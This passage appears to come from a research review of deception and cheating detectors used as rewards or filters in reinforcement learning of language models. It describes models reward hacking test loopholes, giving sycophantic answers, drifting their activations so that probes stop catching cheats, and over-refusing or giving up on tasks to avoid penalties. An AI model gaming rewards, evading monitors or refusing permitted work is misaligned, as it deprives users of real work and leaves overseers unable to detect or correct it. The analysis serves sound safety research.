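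Hollinsworth and colleagues summarize their work more cautiously than their test requires, writing that SOLiD-Defer matches full review only while the FPR is low and that a change of dataset could break the match. The test covered two Llama models. Some of the transferred detectors for Qwen were far worse, with FPRs that approached 100 percent at the highest TPRs. A detector that flags everything gives every answer the same reward, so its labels contain no information.

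The test measured only deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues say they did not consider how the training affected the model's broader capabilities, and DolusChat can't show whether honest answers became less useful. If the truthful answers that the detector flagged had something in common, such as length or a blunt tone, the policy may have learned to avoid that too, and the deception rate would not show it.

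### Refusals and empty answers

The deception rate wouldn't show a rise in refusals either. The judge, GPT-4o, is instructed to label refusals and non-answers "ambiguous", so a policy that refused more often could appear less deceptive.

A model that turns down harmless requests is over-refusing. A detector for dangerous content could teach this through its false alarms, because a refusal seldom looks dangerous. If a helpful answer normally earns h, a refusal earns r and a flag costs c, refusing pays better when

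c × FPR > h − r.

The relevant false positive rate (FPR) is the rate for the kind of question being asked. In an invented example, a helpful answer earns 1 point more than a refusal, and a flag subtracts 3 points. A detector with an FPR of 5 percent takes an average of 0.15 points off helpful answers, so the policy should keep helping. But if the same detector flags 60 percent of good answers about medicine doses, it takes an average of 1.8 points off those answers, and the policy does better by refusing such questions. A detector with a low average FPR can still have a high FPR on some groups of harmless questions.

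Neither Hollinsworth and colleagues nor Wong and colleagues report how often their trained policies refused harmless requests, so the size of this effect can't be estimated from their results. The closest evidence is the few coding runs that collapsed into useless answers. In the example Wong and colleagues describe, the probe's penalty was proportional to its score, and nearly all the answers it flagged were false positives. The policy kept incurring penalties for about 250 steps. Then its share of correct answers and its penalties fell to zero together, which left it with only the small reward for code that compiles.

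That policy gave up a possible 3.0 points per problem to avoid mostly undeserved penalties. Collapse is easy to notice because the answers are plainly useless, but over-refusal on a few topics would be much harder to spot in an overall score.

### Pressure to look innocent

In another run, Wong and colleagues trained the coding policy against their probe at its lowest threshold, with an ordinary penalty for each flag. At the start, the probe flagged about 60 percent of the answers. The policy never took up the cheat, so all of these flags were false alarms. Even so, the probe's scores drifted steadily downwards, a change that wasn't visible in the answers, and by step 400 the probe flagged almost nothing.

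An honest policy would change in this way because of how the reward was set. The penalty for a flag was as large as the credit for a correct solution. If flags were unrelated to correctness, then with a flag rate of 60 percent and a solve rate of 20 percent, false alarms would cause about 60 percent of the variance in reward. Early in training, the policy would have learned more about what the probe flagged than about how to solve the problems.

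The average drift was −0.2, about half the probe's usual drift in runs where the policy cheated and its activations drifted. To measure the drift's effect on the probe, Wong and colleagues tested it on a fixed set of cheating answers from other runs. The probe caught 89 percent of them before training and 48 percent on the trained model's activations.

The drift could be called a correction, since the probe was wrong about more than half of the policy's answers at the start and about almost none at the end. If the policy had stayed honest forever, the drift would have done no harm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that it made the probe more accurate on the answers in the run, but they find the result concerning because the probe also lost much of its ability to detect cheating, and a developer who looked only at the answers would not have noticed.

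The scores of honest and cheating answers both fell, whereas a pure correction would have lowered only the honest scores. The result looks a lot like a higher threshold, since lowering every score by 0.2 has the same effect as raising the run's threshold from 0.29 to 0.49. On the original model, the probe caught 51 percent of cheating answers at a threshold of 0.48, close to the 48 percent it caught after training. The match may be partly luck, because the average drift comes from the policy's own answers and not from the cheating ones.

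Some of the change may also have been a real correction. At a threshold of 0.48, the original probe still flagged nearly 10 percent of acceptable coding answers, while the drifted probe flagged almost none of the policy's. Youden's J was about 0.48 at the low threshold before training, and about the same afterwards if the near-zero flag rate also holds for acceptable answers in general. If it does, the probe still separated cheating from honest work about as well as before, but at a much less sensitive setting than the developer had chosen.

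If that is right, an auditor could recover some of the lost sensitivity by lowering the threshold again. This is a guess, because Wong and colleagues don't report the drifted probe's TPR at other thresholds. If a developer kept the original threshold and the policy learned the cheat later in training, the penalty would apply to only about half of the cheating answers.

This was a single run, and drift can occur without a high false positive rate (FPR). The probe trained on examples of the cheat had a much lower FPR, yet it drifted further in runs that were also free of hacking. False alarms are one source of the pressure, but these runs don't show how much they add. Wong and colleagues advise developers to track the drift itself during training, regardless of how the answers look.

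### False positive rates on new data

All of these harms depend on the FPR, which a developer usually measures on whatever labelled data are available before training. That measurement may be a poor guide to the FPR on the training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained lie detectors on two other datasets, MASK and TrueFalseFacts, and applied them to DolusChat. MASK contains about 1,000 examples in which the system prompt pressures the model to deceive, each with a true and a false statement. TrueFalseFacts contains 612 simple statements, half of them false, presented as replies to a request for a truthful fact.

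The next table compares these detectors at a TPR of 90 percent on DolusChat. The last two columns apply each FPR to the earlier example of 100,000 responses, 1,000 of them bad.

| Detector's training data | Model | FPR on DolusChat | False alarms in the example | Reviews per bad response caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | Llama | 0.3% | 297 | 1.3 |
| DolusChat | Qwen | 1.9% | 1,881 | 3.1 |
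| MASK | Llama | 3.7% | 3,663 | 5.1 |
| TrueFalseFacts | Llama | 14% | 13,860 | 16 |
| MASK | Qwen | 43–67% | 42,570–66,330 | 48–75 |

Policies trained with the transferred detectors told roughly as many undetected lies as those trained with the DolusChat detector, particularly at high TPRs. With full review, the change of dataset therefore affected almost only the cost of labour. For Qwen, that cost would be so high that the developer might as well review most of the data without a detector.

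Some of the gap may come from the amount of training data. The DolusChat detector learned from about 3,200 labelled answers, the MASK detector from 990 and the TrueFalseFacts detector from 612. The kind of lie also matters. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on two different selections from MASK. One included cases of a model denying facts in its system prompt, as in DolusChat, and the other included cases of a model repeating a falsehood after a challenge. The detector trained on the first selection had a lower FPR, but the policies trained with either detector ended up about equally deceptive.

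Some fixes for one model family don't work for another. Hollinsworth and colleagues added a short exchange after each answer, before the probe read the activations. In this exchange, the user asks whether the model responded truthfully and the model says yes. For Llama, this greatly improved the detector trained on TrueFalseFacts and slightly improved the one trained on MASK, but it made the detectors for Qwen worse.

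The FPR can rise even when the task stays the same and only the author of the text changes. Hollinsworth and colleagues took a detector trained on DolusChat's shorter, prewritten answers and applied it to answers the Llama models had written themselves. At high TPRs, it flagged more than half of the 8B model's truthful answers.

Training the detector on the model's own answers as well as prewritten ones lowered its false positive rate (FPR). For the 70B model, the FPR was then about as low as when the detector was trained and used only on prewritten text, up to a true positive rate of 90 percent. Conversely, a 70B detector trained on the model's own answers had a high FPR on prewritten ones.

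This matters a great deal for detectors used in the reward, because in reinforcement learning the policy generates every answer the detector scores. If the detector was trained on text from other models, the mismatch is present from the first step, and the policy's style then keeps changing. At the coding probe's lowest threshold, the FPR was nominally 10 percent, but it was nearly 40 percent on a test set of coding answers, and during the run without hacking it went from about 60 percent at the start to close to zero at the end.

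Fixing the TPR also makes the comparison between datasets look easier than it would be in practice. A developer needs labelled lies from DolusChat to know that a transferred detector catches 90 percent of the lies there. Without them, the developer would have to pick the threshold on the old dataset and could be wrong about both error rates.

### Resetting the threshold during training

If the false positive rate changes during training, the developer can measure it again and move the threshold. An example from robotics is the small detector in *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which predicts when a robot is about to fail at its task. The robot's policy plans a short sequence of movements at a time, and each plan partly overlaps with the one before. At every step, the detector estimates the probability of failure from how much consecutive plans differ and how large the planned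 movements are. It raises an alarm when the highest probability so far exceeds the threshold.

For a policy that is no longer training, Huang and colleagues set the threshold from past successes. They record the highest score in each of n successful attempts, sort these scores from lowest to highest, and use the one at position

(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up,

where α is the false positive rate they are willing to accept. With 99 successes and their default α of 15 percent, the threshold is the 85th score. The method, called split conformal calibration, guarantees that a new successful attempt sets off a false alarm with a probability of at most α, on average over possible calibration sets.

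The guarantee holds only if the new attempts come from the same distribution as the old ones. When Huang and colleagues moved a detector calibrated in simulation to a real robot, it judged only 11 of 24 attempts correctly, although the other two detectors tested did worse. Training breaks the assumption too, because the policy keeps changing.

They therefore recalibrated the detector throughout training when they used it to speed up reinforcement learning. They used PPO, an older method than GRPO, to teach a simulated robot to handle a bottle of salad dressing. After every policy update, they retrained the detector from scratch on up to 400 recent attempts and 200 attempts from before training, which kept enough failures in the data as the robot improved. They then reset the threshold to the 95th percentile of the scores of current successes, plus a margin of 0.02, so no more than about 5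 percent of those successes could score above it.

The detector ended attempts that looked very likely to fail so that the robot could start new ones sooner. The policy reached the final success rate of ordinary training with 2.9 times fewer simulated steps, averaged over three seeds. Part of this reduction came from a simpler change, letting the robot restart immediately after a success instead of waiting for the time limit. Huang and colleagues didn't test the effect of resetting the threshold separately, so the result shows that constant recalibration is workable but not how much it helps.

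The detector's response in this experiment was also milder than a penalty, since it only ended the robot's attempt early. An attempt that was going to fail would have earned nothing anyway, so stopping it took nothing away. But a false alarm could lose the robot a reward by stopping an attempt that might have succeeded.

The method is harder to apply to a detector for lies or cheating. In the robot task, the simulator records which attempts succeeded, so a fresh set of known successes is always available. Developers have no equally easy way to identify honest answers; if they did, they would hardly need a detector. Setting the threshold from all recent answers instead is unsafe. If the developer always flags the highest-scoring 5 percent and cheating spreads to 40 percent of answers, the detector can catch at most one in eight cheating answers.

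Carefully reviewing a small sample of answers at regular intervals would avoid that mistake. To check whether the FPR is still near 5 percent, a developer might review 400 acceptable answers. At that rate, about 20 would be false alarms, and the estimate would be accurate to roughly 2 percentage points either way. This is little work compared with dealing with thousands of false alarms.

Recalibration could also prolong the pressure on the policy. In the coding run without hacking, the penalties stopped once the scores had drifted below the fixed threshold. If the developer had kept lowering the threshold to hold the FPR steady, some honest answers would always have scored just above it, and the policy would have kept gaining reward by pushing its scores down. A developer who resets the threshold of a probe used in the reward would therefore also need to check its TPR on known violations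 each time, because a steady FPR doesn't show that the probe can still detect them.

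## When the reward carries too little information

In GRPO, a detector affects the policy only when it flags some answers to a prompt but not others. If it flags every answer in a group, or none of them, each reward changes by the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean cancels the change. A detector with a very high or very low threshold may therefore have no effect on training, even if it ranks answers well.

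### Groups with identical rewards

Any reward that takes only two values has this problem, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If p is the chance that an answer earns the higher reward and G is the group size, the chance that all the answers earn the same reward is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

Groups in which every answer gets the same reward are common, and the policy learns nothing from them. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models on maths problems with eight answers per group. Rewards differed within only 46 percent of groups for the smaller model and 53 percent for the larger one.

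Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four while training a larger model on school arithmetic. In 69 percent of the groups, all four rewards were identical. The model solved about a quarter of the problems at the start. If it had solved each one a quarter of the time, the formula would give 32 percent. The real figure was higher because the model almost always failed some problems and almost always solved others. After 200 steps, accuracy had risen only from 25.5 to 28.4 percent. With groups of eight, it reached 81.7 percent.

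### The two ends of the threshold

The same formula applies to a detector's flags if p is the share of answers it flags. For a group of 16, the size that Wong and colleagues used, it gives these chances:

| Share of answers flagged | Chance that all 16 get the same verdict |
|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 85% |
| 5% or 95% | 44% |
| 10% or 90% | 19% |
| 50% | less than 0.01% |

The real chances are probably higher, because flag rates also vary between prompts. Early in the coding task, when nearly all answers are honest, about 88 percent of groups would have no flags at the probe's highest threshold. That share would fall to about 20 percent at the middle threshold and almost zero at the lowest.

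If a detector flags almost no answers, what the model learns depends almost entirely on the task reward, including any reward for cheating. The same is true if the detector flags almost every answer, although the training logs would show constant penalties. In the coding task, training would then favour answers that pass the tests, and a cheat that passes would still score higher than an honest failure. If the task reward is also the same for every answer in a group, or if the detector supplies the whole reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

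### Groups in which every answer is a violation

Suppose that all 16 answers to a prompt are violations and earn the same task reward. If the detector flags all of them, the policy learns nothing. If it misses one, that answer has the highest reward in the group and training reinforces it. When the detector misses each answer independently, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − TPR^16.

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, give a formula for how strongly training reinforces the misses. They were studying lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, but it applies to any group with two reward values. If k of the 16 answers earn the higher reward, each of them has an advantage of

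√((16 − k) / k).

A single miss gets √15, or about 3.9, compared with 1 for each miss when the detector misses half the group. These values don't depend on the size of the penalty, so when all the answers are violations, a small penalty reinforces the misses as strongly as a large one.

The last column of the next table shows the total advantage of all the missed answers in a group, averaged over many such groups. These figures come from the two formulas, not from an experiment.

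| TPR | Groups with at least one miss | Average number of misses | Average total advantage of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.7% | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| 0.90 | 81% | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| 0.95 | 56% | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 15% | 0.16 | 0.6 |

Raising the TPR from 0.70 to 0.90 still leaves at least one miss in four out of five groups. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the share of groups with a miss by over 80 percent and the total advantage by about 86 percent. Because a single miss is enough to give the policy something to imitate, the TPR has to reach about 96 percent before most groups contain none. The last few points of sensitivity therefore matter more here than the break-even rule implies, since that rule gives every point of TPR equal weight.

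Even a detector with a TPR of 0.99 misses some violations. Wong and colleagues sampled 256 answers per step for 400 steps, so if every answer were a violation, such a detector would miss about 1,000 over the run. What the policy learns from these misses depends on whether they have something in common. If the detector's errors are random, the missed answers are no different from the flagged ones, and the updates cancel out on average. The calculation also assumes the same TPR for every prompt. If the misses cluster on certain prompts, fewer groups contain a miss, but those groups contain more of them.

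A group in which the detector flags every answer doesn't discourage violations either, because the policy needs at least one honest answer that earns more. In a group with 15 caught violations and one honest correct answer, the honest answer gets an advantage of 3.9.

Some remedies for sparse rewards could make the detector's misses matter more. *DAPO* (2025) introduced a common one, dynamic sampling, which discards groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong and samples more prompts until the batch is full. If a developer applied this filter to the total reward, including the penalty, it would keep a group made up entirely of violations only if the detector missed at least one.

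Nie and colleagues instead gave each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, regardless of how the rest of the group scored, which raised accuracy to 73.8 percent with groups of four. With a detector, this method would discourage violations even when the detector flagged all 16 answers in a group, but it would also penalise all 16 if the flags were false alarms. Nie and colleagues tested it only on maths problems with known answers.

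### Yes-or-no and proportional penalties

A yes-or-no penalty indicates to the policy only which side of the threshold each answer fell on. With the coding probe's middle threshold of 0.48 and the standard weight, answers that score 0.9 and 0.5 both lose 3.0 points, while answers that score 0.4 and 0.1 lose nothing. A proportional penalty takes 2.7, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.3 points from the same four answers. Any reduction in the score then increases the reward, even for an honest answer already well below the threshold.

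This matters most when the task reward is the same for the whole group. Suppose four honest programs compile but fail the tests, and the probe scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Under the yes-or-no penalty, each earns 0.5 and the policy learns nothing. Under the proportional penalty, they earn 0.2, −0.1, −0.4 and −0.7, which gives advantages of about +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. The group contains no information about how to solve the problem, so the entire update goes towards lowering the probe's score. Cutting the penalty to a tenth wouldn't help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would leave the advantages unchanged.

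*LightningRL* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model trained for both accuracy and speed. When every answer in a group was wrong, the speed reward dominated the total reward, which often led to reward hacking.

The risk depends on the detector as well as the form of the penalty. Jiang and colleagues also used proportional penalties, but with the HackTrace detector, heavy penalties nearly eliminated cheating. Wong and colleagues' coding probe gave many honest answers fairly high scores, so their policy could gain more reward by lowering those scores.

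### Runs that gave up on the task

When the penalty was proportional to the probe score and had double weight, 40 percent of the coding runs collapsed into useless answers. An answer could then lose up to 6.0 points. Wong and colleagues say the average penalty was close to the 3.0 points a correct program earns, which implies an average probe score of about 0.5. The table uses that score for honest programs and 0.03 for a program that compiles but makes no attempt at the problem, which is the score of one such answer from their runs.

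| Answer | Reward before penalty | Probe score | Reward, standard weight | Reward, double weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, correct | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Honest, wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| No attempt | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

On a problem that the policy can't solve, making no attempt earns the most at either weight. One non-attempt alongside 15 honest failures with similar scores would get an advantage of nearly 3.9, so non-attempts would quickly become more common. At the standard weight, solvable problems counteract this, because a correct program earns 1.6 points more than no attempt. At double weight, that margin shrinks to about 0.2 points and disappears if the correct program scores above 0.53.

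Training then does little to return the policy to solving problems. Once nearly all its answers are useless in the same way, they get the same reward and the advantages are zero. Only the KL penalty still pulls the policy towards its original behaviour, and it was very weak in these runs.

A yes-or-no penalty of the same size would have done less damage, because false alarms at the probe's middle threshold would have taken an average of about 0.6 points off honest answers instead of 3.0.

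Two of the 12 collapses that Wong and colleagues saw had a different cause. They occurred in runs that gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, and one of those runs had no loophole. In both, the answers grew longer until they hit the length limit.

### Easier problems and partial credit

Problem difficulty affects how strongly training reinforces the first cheats. The easier problems made hacking rarer and later in the unmonitored coding runs, and they also made it rarer in runs with a detector. Wong and colleagues suggest that the additional correct answers counteract the hack.

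The advantage formula could explain this. Suppose that one of 16 answers cheats and earns as much as a correct program. The cheat's advantage is 3.9 if the other 15 answers are wrong, 1.7 if three of them are correct (about what a 20 percent solve rate would give), and 1.0 if seven are correct (close to the solve rate on the easy problems). The correct answers receive the same reinforcement as the cheat, so the policy also gets better at solving problems honestly.

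A detector can remove the cheat's advantage on hard problems, but whether training also discourages the cheat depends on the penalty's weight. At the standard weight of 1, a caught cheat gets a reward of 0.5, the same as an honest program that fails the tests. If the other 15 answers in the group are honest failures without flags, the model learns nothing from the group. If the weight is even slightly above 1, the caught cheat gets a lower reward than the others and has an advantage of −3.9, so training pushes strongly against it.

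Partial credit should also make rewards less sparse, because wrong programs no longer all earn the same amount. Wong and colleagues rewarded each program for the fraction of tests it passed. As expected, the first 50 cheats in a run had a lower average advantage than under the usual reward. But hacking began only slightly later, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. By the end of training, hacking was about as common as under the usual reward.

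### Accurate probes that give nearly constant scores

A probe can be accurate on test data and still give the policy almost nothing to learn from. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, encountered this problem when they trained models to write practice problems for other models. They wanted problems that the target model would solve in one to three of eight attempts. Running the target model on every new problem took a lot of compute, so they trained a probe to predict the result and used its score as the reward.

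Wolf and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on held-out examples wasn't enough to predict whether it would work in training. A probe that gives almost the same score to everything the policy currently writes leaves the policy hardly any basis for improving, so they measured how much each probe's reward varied across 512 outputs from the untrained policy.

Razin, Wang and colleagues had already proved a general version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). Even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly the same reward to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. A less accurate model can train the policy faster if its rewards for those answers differ more. Because policies differ in which answers they are likely to produce, a reward model that works well for one policy may be nearly useless for another.

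Wolf and colleagues provide modest experimental support. Across 12 probes, those with more variation tended to produce a larger gain in reward during short training runs (correlation 0.74). The correlation was 0.95 among the six maths probes, but there was no such relationship among the six coding probes (−0.20), which all had similar amounts of variation. Wolf and colleagues use the measure only as a coarse check to rule out probes with very little variation. Standard GRPO enlarges small differences when it divides by the standard deviation, so a nearly constant probe may produce noisy updates instead of none.

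Constant scores from a detector used as a penalty are a problem when the policy violates in almost every answer and the detector flags them all, but not when the policy is honest and the scores are low. A test set with equal numbers of honest and violating answers wouldn't reveal this problem, because the detector could have an excellent AUC and J on it. A developer would need to sample several answers to each training prompt from the current policy and check how often the flags differ among answers to the same prompt. Variation between prompts doesn't help, because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt.

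## Dropping flagged samples instead of penalising them

Screening leaves flagged rollouts out of the policy update, so training doesn't discourage them. The effect of screening therefore depends on the rollouts that remain, including any violations the detector misses.

### One group under a penalty and under screening

Wong and colleagues also exclude flagged rollouts from the group's mean and standard deviation. They keep the KL penalty on these rollouts so that the total KL loss stays comparable with that of runs without screening.

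The next table shows the advantages in an invented group of eight programs from the coding task. The detector catches two of the three cheats and flags one good program by mistake.

| Program | Reward before any penalty | No detector | Penalty of 3.0 | Penalty of 6.0 | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 honest, correct | 3.5 | +0.8 | +1.7 | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| 1 honest, correct, flagged | 3.5 | +0.8 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
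| 3 honest, wrong | 0.5 | −1.3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 cheats, caught | 3.5 | +0.8 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 1 cheat, missed | 3.5 | +0.8 | +1.7 | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| Total for the three cheats | | +2.3 | +0.6 | −0.8 | +1.2 |

Screening discourages the wrongly flagged program much less than either penalty does. It also discourages the caught cheats less, so nothing offsets the reinforcement of the missed one. Only the larger penalty makes the total for cheating negative.

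This holds beyond the example. The advantages of the answers that remain after screening always add up to zero. A missed cheat gets the highest possible reward, so its advantage can't be negative, and a caught cheat is dropped, so it adds nothing. The total for cheating is therefore zero or more at any TPR, and the total for honest work is zero or less. A penalty reverses this if the detector's J is high enough, but screening has no break-even point, because even a perfect detector only brings the total for cheating down to zero. Cheating can still become rarer, but only if correct honest answers spread faster or the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards a reference model that seldom cheats.

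The argument assumes that cheating earns at least as much as correct honest work. In the medical task, a correct answer earns twice as much as agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. A sycophantic answer that the detector misses therefore gets a negative advantage once more than half of the remaining answers to that question are correct. On the easier questions, the model was right 56 percent of the time at the start of training, so the task reward alone often discouraged sycophancy, which may be why screening helped there. Invented biographies, by contrast, earned more than accurate ones, and screening made the result slightly worse.

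Penalties also work poorly against hacks that the detector misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes tasks with some hacks that a weak monitor can detect and others that it never flags. Policies penalised for the detectable hacks ended up with a high rate of undetectable ones. The paper's alternative, gradient routing, is meant to confine what the model learns from flagged samples to a part of the network that the developer can remove afterwards.

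### Screening with probes and judges

In the coding task, screening with a probe completely prevented representation drift. A penalty gives more reward to answers with lower probe scores, which gradually shifts the policy's activations. Screening treats answers that score 0.1 and 0.4 alike, and it drops an answer that scores 0.9, so the policy never gets a negative signal from it.

Some runs still ended in hacking that exploited blind spots the probe had from the start. At the threshold used for screening, the probe missed about half of the cheating answers in Wong and colleagues' test set. Those answers earned the same reward as correct programs and more than any honest failure. By the calculation above, cheating could have spread even if the misses had been random.

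Screening with a judge brought no benefit. A likely reason is that representation drift can't affect a judge, so screening only removes the deterrent.

The developer could also prevent drift while keeping the penalty by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model. Without a frozen copy, the choice between a penalty and screening depends partly on whether the developer is more worried about the probe becoming unreliable or about the behaviour itself.

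### Perfect labels still let cheating through

Wong and colleagues also screened samples with the environment's own labels, which identify every reward hack. Reward hacking still emerged in four of ten runs.

An answer counted as a hack only if it exploited the loophole successfully and didn't also solve the problem. Screening therefore didn't remove failed attempts to use the loophole or correct programs that also used it. The correct programs earned the full reward, so training reinforced their use of the loophole along with the solution.

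Screening may even have made the loophole look better than honest work, because it removed wrong programs only if they used the loophole. Suppose the model solves 20 percent of problems and the loophole always works. Out of 100 programs that use the loophole, screening drops the 80 wrong ones and keeps the 20 correct ones, which earn 3.5 points each. Out of 100 honest programs, it keeps all 100, including the 80 wrong ones, and they earn an average of 1.1 points.

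With the same labels, a penalty of 3.0 points would have kept the 80 wrong programs in the comparison, each earning 0.5 points, so both groups would have averaged 1.1. In the real runs, failed attempts at the loophole stayed in the data and earned little, which would have narrowed the gap. Wong and colleagues don't give this calculation. Their explanation is that the model doesn't learn that the hack is bad without a penalty.

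This result is a reason to set a lower threshold for a filter than for a penalty. A more sensitive detector may also flag correct programs that use the loophole, which is why Wong and colleagues paired screening with a high false positive rate. Some of these "false alarms" would be flags the developer wants, because the label counts any correct program as acceptable, even one that uses the loophole. A developer with perfect labels could get the same benefit by widening the definition to cover any use of the loophole.

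Lowering the threshold works only if near-violations score higher than ordinary answers, and it also shrinks the batch. The improved medical probe flagged 48 percent of acceptable answers, which would leave about eight answers in a group of 16. If a detector drops half of the answers at random and the model solves 20 percent of problems, the chance that a group has no correct answer left rises from about 3 percent to 19 percent. Wong and colleagues note that heavy screening can sharply increase the number of groups with no training signal.

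### Filtering out performative reasoning

In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) used a filter to change how a model reasons. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and often continue after they could already state the correct answer. Parekh and Goyal call these extra steps "reasoning theater".

To label performative steps, they cut the reasoning off after each step and made the model answer immediately. Every step after the first cut that gave the correct answer counted as performative. They used these labels to train a probe on the original model's activations. During reinforcement learning, a frozen copy of that model read each new answer, the probe scored its steps, and the filter kept the answer only if the average score was below a threshold, τ. Lowering τ drops more answers, as with any detector used for screening. Because the copy is frozen, its activations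 for a given answer don't drift during training. Scoring a programming answer this way took about 319 milliseconds, compared with 533 for a typical training update on one answer.

The filter differs from Wong and colleagues' in one respect. A dropped answer gets an advantage of zero but still counts as a reward of zero in the group's mean and standard deviation. Suppose a group has four correct and four wrong answers, and the filter drops two of the correct ones. The two remaining correct answers each get an advantage of +1.7, compared with +1.4 if the dropped answers were excluded from the mean and standard deviation. The difference matters most when every answer is correct. Excluding the dropped answers would then leave identical rewards and no training signal, but counting them as zeros still reinforces the remaining answers.

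Parekh and Goyal compared the method with ordinary GRPO on four tasks. The table gives the share of answers with a probe score of at least 0.9, a stricter cutoff than the ones used in training. For ToolUse, it gives the average share of planning blocks within an answer.

| Task | τ in training | Performative, GRPO | Performative, filtered | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
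| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.5 | 0.6% | 0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 0.5 | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.2 | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |

Parekh and Goyal report reductions of 11 to 100 percent, but the 100 percent is a fall from three answers in 500 to none. The only convincing evidence in the table is from LiveCodeBench. GPT-4.1, which judged the answers without seeing the probe's scores, rated 73 of 100 as faithful after filtered training, up from 49, so the policy probably hadn't just learned to lower its probe score. The probe also separated performative answers from the others perfectly throughout training, though it had been slightly less accurate on its original test data.

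The programming task was also the only one in which accuracy fell. The filtered model solved about 24 of 131 problems and the ordinary one about 28, a difference that could easily be chance. Parekh and Goyal report a headline rise from 30 to 37 percent on this task, but that compares the best scores from checks during training, when they sampled several answers per problem. They trained only one model per condition, so the results don't show how much scores would vary with the random seed.

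They describe the threshold of 0.2 for programming as "empirically selected" and say that their thresholds match how often answers earn a reward in each task. Programming rewards were rare, so they filtered more heavily. Rare rewards could instead be a reason to filter less, because dropping correct answers does more damage when there are few of them. Performative programming answers were also more likely to be correct. The ordinary model's accuracy was about 33 percent in the most performative third of its answers and 9 percent in the least performative third.

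The choice between a threshold of 0.2 and one of 0.5 may not have mattered much by the end of training, because few answers scored between the two. About 42 percent of the ordinary model's test answers scored at least 0.2, and 33 percent scored at least 0.5. Most answers scored either very low or fairly high.

Parekh and Goyal also propose a schedule that would automatically raise τ from 0.2 to 0.5 as the average reward rose from 0.1 to 0.4. They applied the formula afterwards to three saved versions of the programming model. At an accuracy of 11 percent it gave a τ of 0.21, close to the value they had chosen by hand, and at 18 percent it gave 0.28. No training run used the schedule, so it is unknown whether it would have produced a better model.

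Dropping answers probably worked better here than in the coding task because performative reasoning isn't what earns the reward. A correct answer earns the same reward whether its reasoning is concise or padded, so dropping the padded answers still leaves concise ones for the policy to learn from. By contrast, when the model can't solve a problem honestly, removing the cheats leaves no successful answer to imitate. Parekh and Goyal didn't train a model with a penalty based on the probe's score, so their results don't show whether dropping answers works better than penalising them. They did test a length penalty, which increased the performative share on the programming task to 37.4 percent.

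### Removing cheats before fine-tuning

*Countdown-Code* compares penalties with filtering in a setting where the labels are nearly perfect. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can cheat by changing the problem or the test. The environment checks the arithmetic separately, so the researchers know whether each answer is a real solution.

The cheating began in the fine-tuning data. The researchers collected about 16,000 worked examples from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Fewer than 200 of these, about 1.2 percent, were cheats. After fine-tuning on all 15,599, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in almost none of its answers. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 96 percent.

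The researchers tried four remedies with this model, and all of them brought cheating below 20 percent. Two worked through the prompt. Telling the model not to tamper with the test left it solving about 40 percent of the problems with a mild instruction and none with a strict one. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model to exploit the loophole during training and drops that instruction afterwards, also reduced the number of problems solved early in training, and performance only partly recovered. The other two remedies preserved performance better:

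- **Penalties during reinforcement learning.** An ordinary pass earned 1 point, and a detected cheat lost 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 of it. Larger penalties suppressed cheating more effectively, and the model kept getting better at solving the problems.
- **Removing the cheats before fine-tuning.** The researchers then ran the same reinforcement learning with no penalty. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78 percent of the problems, the best result of any condition.

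The penalties were fairly weak. Even with the largest penalty, a caught cheat earned 0.25 points and a failed honest attempt earned nothing, so cheating still had a higher expected reward on any problem that the model had less than a 25 percent chance of solving honestly. The comparison shows that removing the cheats worked better than these particular penalties. A penalty greater than 1 would have been a stronger test.

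Filtering requires an exact check of the 15,599 examples, but only once, whereas a penalty requires running a detector on every rollout, at least 120,000 in this experiment. Detection is easier in this environment than in most other tasks, because every cheat changes something the model was not supposed to change, so a simple comparison of the files before and after is enough.

A real filter with a TPR of 90 percent would miss about 19 of the roughly 190 cheats, leaving them as 0.12 percent of the data. The researchers didn't test a level that low. In a separate comparison, they trained three smaller models on datasets of 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were cheats. The models trained with 5 percent cheats started cheating later than the others. One Llama model still ended up cheating about 80 percent of the time at every level, while a Qwen model levelled off at about 19 percent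 when trained with 5 percent cheats and around 50 percent when trained with more. Missing a few cheats may therefore only delay the problem, depending on the model.

### Filtering pretraining data

Developers can also apply a detector to pretraining data, the huge body of text from which a model first learns. They usually do this to keep the model from acquiring hazardous knowledge. A miss leaves a hazardous document in the data, and a false alarm removes a harmless one.

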